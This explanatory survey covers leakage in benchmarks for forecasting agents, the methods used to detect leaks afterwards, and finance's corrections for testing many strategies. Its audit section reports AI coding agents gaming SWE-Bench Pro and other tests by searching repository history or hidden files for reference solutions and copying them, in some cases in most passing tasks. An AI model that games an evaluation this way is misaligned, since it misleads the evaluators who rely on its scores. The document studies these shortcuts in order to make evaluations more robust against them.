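FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, stores web pages but not search results. For its benchmark Bench to the Future, it writes questions about coming events and crawls pages for each question while the answer is still unknown. Once the outcomes are known, agents forecast them from the stored pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, which had tens of thousands of pages per question. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes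 the second, which had 1,417 questions about the last months of 2025 and an average of 10,100 pages per question.

The current edition has 2,386 questions, 2,015 yes-or-no and 371 numeric, according to FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026). The company's earlier post *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives a total of 1,907, as does Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. FutureSearch adds questions as more events resolve, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the number of numeric questions fell from 392 to 371. Reports of a score on this benchmark should therefore include the question count.

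Agents search the stored pages with a tool called RetroSearch, which handles each query in four steps:

1. It sends the query to Google as Google works today.
2. It looks up each result among the stored pages and drops any result that has no stored copy.
3. A simple language model writes a new summary of each remaining page from the stored text.
4. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

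FutureSearch's server also enforces a cutoff date for each question, so the agent can't get a later document by asking for it.

The frozen text of the pages in this benchmark satisfies the financial rule, but the search results don't. Today's Google determines which stored pages the agent finds and in what order, so ranking leakage remains. The agent may also be unable to find a useful stored page that Google no longer returns, and the same query can give different results next month.

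Liptay and colleagues' results offer a rough check on how much the ranking helps. They gave four agents the 1,417 questions twice, once with RetroSearch and once with only research summaries that an earlier project had compiled from the live web. Claude Opus 4.6 got a better Brier score with its own searches (0.131 against 0.153). The other three scored about the same either way (0.143 against 0.141 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.151 against 0.156 for GPT-5.4, and 0.165 against 0.163 for Grok 4.20). If today's ranking gave away much about the outcomes, all four should have scored better with their own searches. This evidence is indirect, though, because the summaries may have been better research than three of the agents could do, which would hide a gain from the ranking.

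A fixed set of pages makes it easier to compare two agents, since both answer the same questions from the same material. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch measured a lead of 0.010, plus or minus about 0.003, for its own system over the best single model. Leakage shared by both agents doesn't necessarily cancel out, because an agent that runs more searches gets more hints from the ranking.

### Search results recorded while the questions were open

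ForecastGym records the search results themselves. For its first batch, Tao and colleagues chose 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi on 14 September 2026, all due to close within two weeks. Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries for each question to find the source that would settle it, the latest news, how often similar events occur, and reasons the likely outcome might not happen.

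The researchers' software sent these queries to four search services: Exa, Tavily, Serper and Parallel. If a service's results left a gap, the software could send that service two more queries. It stored every result with its query and time of retrieval, and stopped collecting before the event began. If it missed a collection, it did not fill it in later. The batch contains about 131,000 search results and 614 evidence states, each holding what the services returned for one question at one time.

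Once the outcomes are known, an agent can replay the record. It receives one search service's results in date order and makes a forecast at each recorded state without contacting the live web. Because every run uses the same recorded evidence, researchers can change only the model, or only the search service, and see what difference it makes.

The replay hides a few of the recorded items. Some, 6.5% of all results, show the market's own price, which a model could copy. Others carry a date later than the state's, usually the date of the upcoming event they preview. Under the financial rule those previews belong in the test, so hiding them removes some legitimate evidence. But the websites assigned those dates before the event happened, so the outcome can't affect which items the replay hides.

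An agent in ForecastGym can't write new queries, and it reads the text that the services returned instead of opening the pages. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model judges evidence much more than how well it finds it.

That limit probably affects the scores. Tao and colleagues looked at the 111 states in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 on the Brier score. A language model given the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missing public information as to misreading. Usually, either another service had returned the missing fact or no query had targeted it. In other cases, the information was in sales trackers or streaming counts that the search services didn't cover. For one album, every service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

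### An archive with its own ranking, plus screened live pages

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, which lets agents write their own queries. Its 287 questions all have an as-of date of 1 July 2026. In the standard setting, FABench reserves half the places in each list of search results for documents from a stored archive and half for live web pages.

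The archive holds 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web, captured between September 2025 and the as-of date. It also holds the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles saved before that date. The search tool ranks documents by keywords and counts word frequencies only within the archive. Later events can't change the text or the ranking, so both satisfy the financial rule.

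The choice of Wikipedia articles still involves hindsight. The researchers listed the articles when they wrote the questions, and they wrote some of those questions with the outcomes visible. The list could therefore hint at the outcomes, even though every version of the articles is old. The effect is probably small, because the news pages were collected without regard to the questions.

For the other half of the results, the search tool queries today's Google with a date limit and fetches each page as it is now. A language model then removes menus, advertisements and lists of recommended articles, and judges whether the remaining text was public before the as-of date. The model is given that date but not the question or the answer. A prediction published in June passes even if it came true in July. If the page contains later information, or its timing remains unclear, the tool withholds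 the whole page.

The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. To check its consistency, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages twice, once at the low effort setting used in the tests and once at a high setting. The decisions agreed 95.7% of the time. The model passed only 14 pages, or 0.5%, at low effort that it judged to be leaks at high effort. If such misses were spread at random, an agent that saw 50 pages would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. The true miss rate could be higher, because the model may make the same mistake at both settings.

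Wang and colleagues criticise Bench to the Future for using Google's current ranking. Their own setup avoids this fault only in its archive, because in the live half that ranking still determines which pages the reviewer receives.

Others have given up the live web altogether. *FutureSim* (2026) replays 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. It chose a local archive after finding faults in the date filter of the Brave search engine. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasting agents on a similar dated news archive.

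### A filter that knows the answer

In Agentic Time Machine, by Chai and colleagues, the agent searches the live web rather than an archive, and a language model removes unsuitable results before the agent sees them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also filters live results, first with a date limit and then with a check for later edits.

The filter in Agentic Time Machine receives the question, the as-of date and the correct answer. It removes any item that states or strongly implies the answer, or that is dated after the as-of date. It lets through a page with no clear date, whereas FABench would withhold the page if the reviewer couldn't determine its timing.

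Chai and colleagues labelled 150 sets of search results and 150 page visits to check the filter. It missed 2 of 26 leaks in the search results and none of 41 in the pages, but it blocked 14 of the 109 safe pages. One of the misses involved a question about which film would top a weekly box-office chart on 19 March 2026. A search result labelled 17 April 2019 listed the takings for 13–15 March 2026, with *Hoppers*, the correct answer, in first place.

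Undated pages caused another kind of error. An agent had to forecast where the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, would close on 23 January 2026. It found an undated LinkedIn post that gave the index's value on some other day as 54,110.5, and submitted that number. The index closed at 53,846.87.

Giving the filter the answer helps it detect spoilers, but also leads it to remove items for their content, which breaks the financial rule. One question was whether the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Oscar for Best Picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published its final predictions, which included *Bugonia*. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the right answer, even though anyone forecasting that day could have read it.

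### How removing leaks can bias what remains

A filter is neutral if the outcome doesn't affect which of the old pages survive:

P(kept | page at t, yes) = P(kept | page at t, no).

A page exactly as it stood on the as-of date should have the same chance of reaching the agent whether or not the event later happened. This applies Fonseca's condition for look-ahead to the evidence instead of the decision.

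A filter that knows the answer can fail this test badly. Suppose ten critics publish predictions before an awards announcement. Eight expect a certain film to be nominated and two don't. Suppose also that films in this position are nominated 80% of the time, and that the agent uses the share of critics as its forecast. With all ten predictions it answers 80%, and its average Brier score is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

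Now let the filter block half of the predictions that turn out to be right. If the film is nominated, the agent finds four critics in favour and two against, and answers 67%. If the film isn't nominated, the agent finds eight in favour and one against, and answers 89%. Its average score becomes

0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.79 ≈ 0.25,

about the same as always answering 50%. The agent's judgement hasn't changed, but the filter has pushed the evidence away from the truth in both cases.

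The real effect should be smaller, because Chai and colleagues' filter blocked only 13% of safe pages, and many of those may not have been predictions. The researchers defend blocking when in doubt. They argue that a missed leak ends the agent's reasoning, while a blocked page only means a few more searches, because the web usually repeats the same information elsewhere. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions in other publications. But the filter was inconsistent, and would have blocked those predictions too if it had applied the same reasoning to every article.

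When the filter blocks a page, the agent receives a notice that access is restricted. An agent that learned how the filter works could infer from this notice that the predictions in a blocked article were probably right. FABench avoids this by returning the same error whether a page is withheld, blocked or unavailable.

Even a reviewer that doesn't know the answer can fail the test of neutrality, because websites update some pages in response to the outcome. Suppose ten companies announce in May that they will release a product in July. Six do, and change their pages to "available now". The other four miss the date and leave their old pages online. A reviewer working in August correctly withholds the six updated pages and passes the four old ones. The agent then finds announcements only for products that missed the date. If it trusts them, it will be wrong every time, even though six of the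 ten original announcements were right.

This is survivorship bias, with web pages in place of investment funds. The remedy, as in finance, is to start with every page that existed on the as-of date, including pages that later changed. FABench does this for Wikipedia, where it can fetch the old version of a page instead of withholding the new one. On most other websites, it can fetch the old version only if Common Crawl copied the page in time.

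### What the choice does to scores

Blocking leaks lowers scores most on questions whose answers can appear directly on a page. In Chai and colleagues' test, the five models lost 30 to 50 points on questions that mostly required a number, such as a share price, but only 10 to 28 on questions with a few options, where models can already score well by guessing.

Chai and colleagues also compared scores under their filter with scores on live questions and found a correlation of 0.92. That is encouraging, but the 11 data points came from repeated runs of only five methods, four of which used the same model. A high correlation also can't show that the scores are at the right level, because it would stay the same if the filter lowered every agent's score by the same amount.

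FABench allows a more direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran each agent without search, with the archive only, with screened live pages only, and with both. The table shows four of their eight models, with scores converted here to Brier scores (lower is better).

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened live pages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
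| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.192 |

Most of the gain from search came from the archive, which contains no later text. All eight models did slightly better with screened live pages, by about 0.008 on average. The difference could come from leaks that the screening missed or from useful pages that the archive lacks. It was clearest on health questions, for which the best source is often a regulator's or company's own website.

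Wang and colleagues treat this small lead as the most that missed leaks could have added, but leaks could have added more if the clean live pages were less useful than the archive. Still, the lead is tiny compared with the effect of an ordinary date filter. In Tao and colleagues' test, date-filtered results from Exa improved Gemini's score by 0.144, and those results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. The questions and models differ, but the screening does seem to remove most of the leakage.

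More coverage doesn't always improve forecasts. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September, which it didn't. With only the archive, every model put the chance at 40% or less. With only live pages, four models put it at between 50% and 75%, at least two of them after finding an unofficial launch window on social media.

The search service affects the score even when there is no leakage. In ForecastGym's replay, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.212 with Parallel's results, 0.213 with Exa's, 0.218 with Tavily's and 0.255 with Serper's. That range of 0.043 is wider than the gap of 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models when all of them used Tavily's results. Changing the service also changed the order of the models, though with only four models that could be chance. An evaluator who compares two agents that use different search services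 may therefore be measuring the difference between the services.

The benchmarks also differ in how well agents did. Every model in ForecastGym trailed the market prices. In FABench, the leading agents did about as well as Polymarket on the 54 questions that had a matching market, and the best three were slightly ahead. FABench's agents could do their own research, which may explain the difference. But the questions and most of the models were different too, 54 questions is a small sample, and a few missed leaks would also have helped the agents.

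### Coverage, cost and shelf life

The table compares the designs. FABench has two rows because its archive also works by itself.

| Design | Can later text get in? | Does today's ranking matter? | What the agent may miss | New test dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Only if a stored page has the wrong date | Yes | Pages nobody stored or Google no longer returns | Need a new crawl in advance |
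| ForecastGym | No | No | Anything outside the fixed queries | Need a new recording in advance |
| FABench, archive only | No | No | Most pages other than news | Any past date the archive covers |
| FABench, live pages | Yes, if the reviewer misses it | Yes | Pages changed since the as-of date | Any past date, but results vary |
| Agentic Time Machine | Yes, if the filter misses it | Yes | Changed pages and correct predictions | Any past date, but results vary |

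Cost isn't a strong reason to avoid recording. Tao and colleagues paid about $130 for all the searches in their batch, less than $1 per question, and any number of models can reuse the results. Wang and colleagues spent about $1,200 reviewing live pages across all their runs. Running the agents can cost more than either. FutureSearch estimates that one pass over its 1,907 questions costs about $2,000, or more than $6,000 with the newest models at their highest settings. Agentic Time Machine has no collection costs, but it needs extra model calls to check search results and pages during every test.

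Recorded benchmarks go out of date quickly, because new models may have learned the outcomes in training. The second edition of Bench to the Future covers October to December 2025. When Liptay and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, the model appeared to use later information. The third edition has as-of dates in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026. FutureSearch asked that model about five events from that May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. The company found no sign that the model had learned the outcomes, but it can't rule out that training on more recent news helped the model choose better searches.

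ForecastGym is stricter and ranks a model only on batches that opened after the model's release. GPT-6.1 Sol was too new to be ranked because it came out on 29 September 2026, 15 days after the first batch opened.

Evaluators can move FABench's as-of date without planning ahead, because Common Crawl collects news continuously. Wang and colleagues have already built another set of questions for 1 March 2026. When a new model comes out, an evaluator can choose an as-of date after the model's training cutoff and run the test once enough events have resolved. The live half of such a test gets worse as websites change their pages, while the archive stays the same.

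## Detecting leakage after a test has run

Even a carefully sealed test can leak, and an evaluator may have to judge results from an unsealed test that somebody else ran. An auditor can find leakage afterwards in three ways: by reading the transcripts for signs that an agent retrieved the answer, by checking the date of each claim in its written reasoning, or by testing whether a model's forecasts are better for events whose outcomes it remembers.

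### Scale AI's transcript audit

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) audited 3,810 transcripts in which agents had passed a task. The transcripts covered 29 model-benchmark pairs across five benchmarks.

The audit begins with a program that searches each transcript for warning signs, such as contact with outside websites or commands that display a repository's history. If the agent looked at the history, the program compares what the agent saw with what it submitted. A language model then reads the transcript and labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific shortcut and that the shortcut affected the score or was meant to.

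A second judge then argues the opposite case. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second looks for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge rejected it, the second checks whether the evidence supports the first judge's reasons. Another model settles disagreements. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

In one violation, GPT-5.6 searched the history of Ansible, a tool for managing computers, and found the commit that had solved its task. It read the finished file and submitted a nearly identical one.

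To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. This check leaves out the eight transcripts on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. With only 31 cases, a perfect result is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as a violation if any of the agent's passing attempts was one.

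| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate exceeded 13%. Most of the recent fall came from models copying reference solutions and hidden tests less often. Across all five benchmarks, the number of such violations recorded by the audit fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

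Luo and colleagues warn against treating these rates as traits of the models. Access to the network and to the stored history differed between runs, so the newest models may have had fewer leaks available to them. The researchers therefore don't attribute the fall in rates to better alignment.

The set of tasks also changed, because the rates cover only tasks that a model passed. If a model stops copying a fix, it may fail the task, which then drops out of its rate. To measure this effect, the researchers recalculated Fable 5's rate using only the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed. The result was 67%, so the change of tasks explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

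However, the rise from 24% to 73% may understate the real difference, because Opus 4.7 had three chances to commit a violation on each task and Fable 5 had one. The tasks may also be unrepresentative. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 of its tasks, which would be surprising for an older model on a random sample of this benchmark.

The change in behaviour made the newer Claude model look worse. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 only 36. Of the 13 tasks that dropped out of the comparison, 12 had been violations for Fable 5. Much of the difference came from passes that Fable 5 had not earned, but a reader who saw only the scores could conclude that Fable 5.1 was a weaker programmer.

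### Why an earlier audit found only 0.1%

CAISI, a US government centre, found far less leakage in 2025. Hamin and Edelman report that agents solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by looking up newer code in 0.1% of CAISI's transcripts.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how several AI reviewers read each transcript and the centre combined their scores. Early versions of the reviewers were deliberately oversensitive and might flag any use of internet search, leaving staff to remove false alarms by hand. The reviewers became more reliable when they also received the intended solution.

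CAISI's figure is a share of all transcripts, including failures, while Scale AI's figures are shares of passed tasks. This difference explains little of the gap, because if CAISI's agents had passed half their tasks, the rate among passes would still be only 0.2%. CAISI also labels its figure a lower bound.

The age of the models probably matters more. CAISI tested models from 2025 or earlier, and in Scale AI's audit the oldest OpenAI model had a rate of only 2%. CAISI ran this benchmark with the internet available, so a lack of web access can't be the reason. Others had run it offline, which CAISI learned only by reading their published transcripts. CAISI has since moved its coding tests fully offline.

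Audits of the same model and benchmark can produce different results. Cursor's auditor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in most of its SWE-Bench Pro transcripts. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, found shortcuts in only 14 of 130 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts, although they had selected suspicious ones and used Opus 4.8 by default. Different network access or a stricter standard of proof could explain the difference, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

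### What an audit misses

Shao and colleagues tested their auditor on 53 transcripts from a set of scientific research questions. People had found that the agent copied its solution from the source paper in 38 of them, and the auditor caught 29 of these. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. In the other three transcripts, the agent answered from memory without using any tools. The auditor flagged none of these because there were no tool calls to find.

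An audit therefore gives a lower bound on leakage, as long as false alarms are rare. Here it flagged 31 transcripts, but at least 38 had a leaked solution, or 41 counting the remembered ones.

An auditor that detects leaks well in short transcripts may miss more of them in long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Something other than length may explain the drop, and recognising success is a different task from recognising a leak.

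An auditor also needs to see every step, because a copied fix can look the same as one the agent worked out. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in transcripts from a simulated support desk. Four types of error left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply had no way to tell those runs from error-free ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of these errors, and flagged error-free runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these errors and flagged none of 100 error-free runs. Reports of how many leaks an auditor catches should therefore also include how often it flags clean transcripts.

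### Scoring each claim in a forecast

A transcript audit can establish that an agent saw later information but not how much the information influenced its answer. Zhang and colleagues measure this influence with a score called Shapley-DCLR, short for Shapley-weighted decision-critical leakage rate. They split the model's written reasoning into single claims and calculate

Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|.

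Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the as-of date and 0 otherwise. The weight φᵢ is the claim's Shapley value, the average amount the claim adds to the prediction score across every order in which the model could receive the claims.

Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by the end of September, with an as-of date of 1 August. For simplicity, let the score be the forecast probability that she will. With no claims, the model's forecast is 20%. The claim that her party lost its majority in May adds 12 percentage points, and the claim that her approval rating fell in July adds 6. A claim that she resigned on 3 September takes the forecast to 92%, regardless of which other claims the model is given.

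Three claims can be ordered in six ways. The lost majority adds 12 points in the three orders where it comes before the resignation and nothing in the other three, so its weight is the average, 6 points. The resignation adds 72 points when it comes first and less when the other claims have already raised the forecast.

| Claim | Points added in the six orders | Weight | Leaked? |
|---|---|---|---|
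| Party lost its majority | 12, 12, 12, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | No |
| Approval rating fell | 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | No |
| Minister resigned | 72, 72, 66, 60, 54, 54 | 63 | Yes |

The score is 63 / (6 + 3 + 63) = 87.5%, even though only one of the three claims leaked, because that claim had most of the weight.

For real reasoning, the researchers have to rerun the model with different subsets of its claims. They try every subset if there are eight or fewer claims, which takes at most 256 runs, and otherwise sample up to 1,200 subsets.

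Detecting leakage also requires finding out when each claim became public, and the dates a model gives are unreliable. In one test, a model had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model cited his settlement with the regulator and dated it to late August, but a search showed the settlement came on 29 September. The leaked claims carried 46% of the weight.

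### Removing the leaked claims

The same checks can also work as a filter while a model is forecasting. Zhang and colleagues built a system called TimeSPEC, which works as follows:

1. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons.
2. A supervisor checks when each claim became public, searching for the date if necessary.
3. If any claim leaked, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks.
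4. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

On the control questions, which were too recent for the models to remember, the leaked share was 17% to 19% with date-filtered search alone and 2.7% to 4.2% with TimeSPEC. On the older questions, TimeSPEC cut leakage by more than 80% from the same baseline, while the models' Brier scores worsened by only 0.003 to 0.015. But TimeSPEC and the leakage score use the same method to check dates, so the score may also miss leaks that the supervisor misses.

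The score also covers only what the model writes. Among the healthcare companies in the share-ranking test set in December 2019, the model with TimeSPEC ranked Moderna first, citing the share's recovery during 2019, and received a leakage score of zero. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an honest forecast. But Moderna did come first, because of its COVID-19 vaccine, and a model that remembered this could have chosen Moderna and then found a reason from 2019 to justify the choice.

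A loss of accuracy under TimeSPEC also doesn't always measure how much the model relied on leaks. In one question, the model had to predict how much the basketball player Kevin Durant would earn in his next contract, as of a week before he agreed to about $41 million a year. With date-filtered search, the model found the contract and gave almost exactly that figure. With TimeSPEC, it predicted $29.5 million, and the researchers attribute the gap to the leak. But in another run, the model legitimately cited league rules that set a maximum salary of about $39.9 million for a player with his experience, so a forecaster could have come close to the right answer without any leak.

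### Testing whether a model remembers the outcome

A model's memory of an outcome can leave a statistical pattern in its forecasts even if it never appears in a transcript. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures how strongly a model recalls an outcome, then tests whether its forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger.

They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read the probability it assigned to each answer and defined its lookahead propensity as

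R = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model is highly confident about the outcome, and a value near 0 means it is highly uncertain. For example, on 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a large government loan, and its shares more than tripled the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

Separately, the model read 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 and classified each as bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (+1) for the company's shares. Calling this forecast F, the researchers estimated the next day's return, in percent, as

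return = company and date effects + 0.141F + 0.024R + 0.162(F × R).

The last term tests for leakage. Where the model recalls nothing, good news goes with a return 0.141 percentage points higher than neutral news does. Where recall is complete, the difference is 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points, more than twice as large. An increase in recall of one standard deviation strengthened the forecasts' average effect by about 32%. In a second test, which used company calls with investors to predict spending on buildings and equipment, it strengthened the effect by 12%.

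The researchers repeated the first test on headlines from 2024, after the model's training cutoff. Recall fell almost to zero, and the extra effect was no longer statistically significant. The forecasts still predicted returns, so they didn't depend entirely on memory.

The extra effect has another possible explanation. The forecast can only be bad, neutral or good, so a huge government loan counts the same as a minor contract. If the model remembers major news best, and major news also moves prices more, its forecasts would look stronger on well-remembered days even if the forecasts didn't draw on memory. The 2024 comparison can't rule this out, because that year had no well-remembered days.

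The test also checks only whether memory affects a set of forecasts. It can't identify which individual forecasts are contaminated, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that it measures how large the contamination is. A result near zero could mean that the model didn't use its memory, or that the sample was too small to detect an effect.

Coding benchmarks have similar memory tests, in which a model must identify the file that needs fixing or reproduce the project's code. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) cautions that signs of memorization alone don't show how a model got the information.

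### Closing a route without closing the channel

Once an audit finds a leak, the evaluator can block it and repeat the agent's steps. If the steps no longer work, that route is closed, but the same information may be available another way. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish a route from a channel, which includes every route to the same information. They consider a channel closed only if agents also fail to reach the information in new attempts, and only for the agents and number of attempts tested.

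In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair to the environment removed the fix from the stored history, and repeating the original commands retrieved nothing. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers deleted the copy, and no agent reached the protected content in the next round.

A few attempts in which the agent finds no leaked copy are weak evidence that none remains. An agent with a one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining copy on each attempt would miss it four times in a row with probability (6/7)⁴ ≈ 0.54.

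In another benchmark, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models downloaded an existing description, each from a different repository. Blocking those addresses would have left any other copies accessible, so the researchers cut off the network. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded, and it did so by working from the robot's geometry.

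The need for new attempts is one way agent evaluations differ from financial backtests. Look-ahead bias usually gets into a backtest by accident, as it apparently did at F-Squared, or because a researcher tries many versions of a strategy and keeps the most profitable one, which may be profitable because of an error. The strategy itself doesn't search for errors, so having next week's prices in the data does no harm if its rules never use them. An agent, however, explores its environment during the test and may find any leak it can reach.

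An auditor in finance can check a strategy's data and code once, and the result holds until somebody changes them. An agent benchmark that was clean with one model can leak with the next, even if nobody has changed the benchmark. Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 passed, Fable 5 alone committed violations on 25, and Opus 4.7 alone on one. In the same comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1 Codex, the counts were 70 and 1. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the audit for each new model.

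## How finance corrects for the number of strategies tried

A researcher can use perfect point-in-time data and still report a misleading backtest by testing many strategies and publishing only the best. The same problem arises when an AI developer tests many versions of a model and submits the best one to a leaderboard.

### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

Suppose a strategy is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0. Over a limited period, luck will push its measured ratio above or below 0. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues use the result that the measured annual ratio is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. With five years of data, the standard deviation is 0.45, so the strategy has a 1.3% chance of showing a ratio above 1.

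A researcher who tries 45 such strategies has 45 chances. For N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the average value of the largest draw is approximately

M(N) = (1 − g) z(1 − 1/N) + g z(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Here z(p) is the value that a draw falls below with probability p, g is 0.5772 and e is 2.718. On average, one draw in N exceeds the first z value, and one in 2.718N exceeds the second. The gap between the two values reflects how widely the largest draw varies. The average of the largest draw lies 0.5772 of the way from the first value to the second.

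For 45 trials, the two values are 2.01 and 2.40, so

M(45) = 0.4228 × 2.01 + 0.5772 × 2.40 ≈ 2.24.

Multiplying by the standard deviation of 1/√5 gives 2.24 / 2.24 = 1.0. A researcher who tries 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best to show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.

With 45 trials, the chance that at least one strategy exceeds 1 is 1 − (1 − 0.013)⁴⁵, or about 44%, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find one. The best of the 45 still averages 1 because it sometimes exceeds 1 by a lot.

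Researchers can try many versions of a strategy without noticing. A strategy with seven on/off settings has 2⁷ = 128 versions. If all of them were worthless and their results were independent, the best would show a Sharpe ratio of 2.6 on average in a one-year backtest.

A high Sharpe ratio that comes from luck doesn't persist. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly generated random price paths with no trend, chose the path with the highest Sharpe ratio in the first half of the period, and followed it through the second. The chosen paths had ratios from 1.2 to 2.6 in the first half, but from −1.5 to 1.5 in the second, with an average of about 0.

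### Minimum backtest length

The same formula shows how much data a given number of trials requires. If the best worthless strategy should have an expected Sharpe ratio of no more than S, then M(N)/√y must not exceed S. Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length in years:

y = (M(N) / S)².

The table shows the result for S = 1.

| Independent trials | M(N) | Minimum years of data |
|---|---|---|
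| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 23.7 |

The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of trials. Going from a thousand trials to a million requires only a little over twice as much data. Bailey and colleagues also give a quick upper limit for N trials, 2 ln(N)/S², which is 7.6 years for 45 trials when S is 1.

A backtest of the minimum length is still not good evidence that a strategy works. If a researcher tries 45 strategies on five years of data and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1, luck alone would produce that result on average. The minimum length rules out backtests that are clearly too short, but judging a particular result takes a further test.

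### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, provide such a test. It corrects for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The steps are as follows:

1. Calculate the Sharpe ratio of every trial, and the variance V of those ratios.
2. Estimate N, the number of independent trials.
3. Calculate a hurdle, H = √V × M(N). As the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) illustrates, a wider spread among the trials raises the hurdle because it makes an extreme result more likely.
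4. Calculate how many standard errors the best ratio S lies above the hurdle:

   x = (S − H) √(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + (k − 1)S²/4).

5. Find the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. This is the deflated Sharpe ratio.

In step 4, T is the number of returns, and S and H are ratios per period, such as per day, rather than per year. The skewness a is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k is high if extreme returns are common. A normal distribution has a = 0 and k = 3. Many strategies earn small, steady profits and occasionally have a large loss, which makes their measured Sharpe ratios less reliable.

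Suppose the best of 45 independent trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,250 trading days (about five years), and the trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, which is what luck alone would produce. The annual hurdle is 0.45 × 2.24 ≈ 1.0. If returns are normal, the best ratio is 1.1 standard errors above the hurdle, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 87%. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 15, it falls to 84%. If this had been the only trial, the hurdle would have been 0, and the deflated Sharpe ratio with normal returns would have been above 99.9%.

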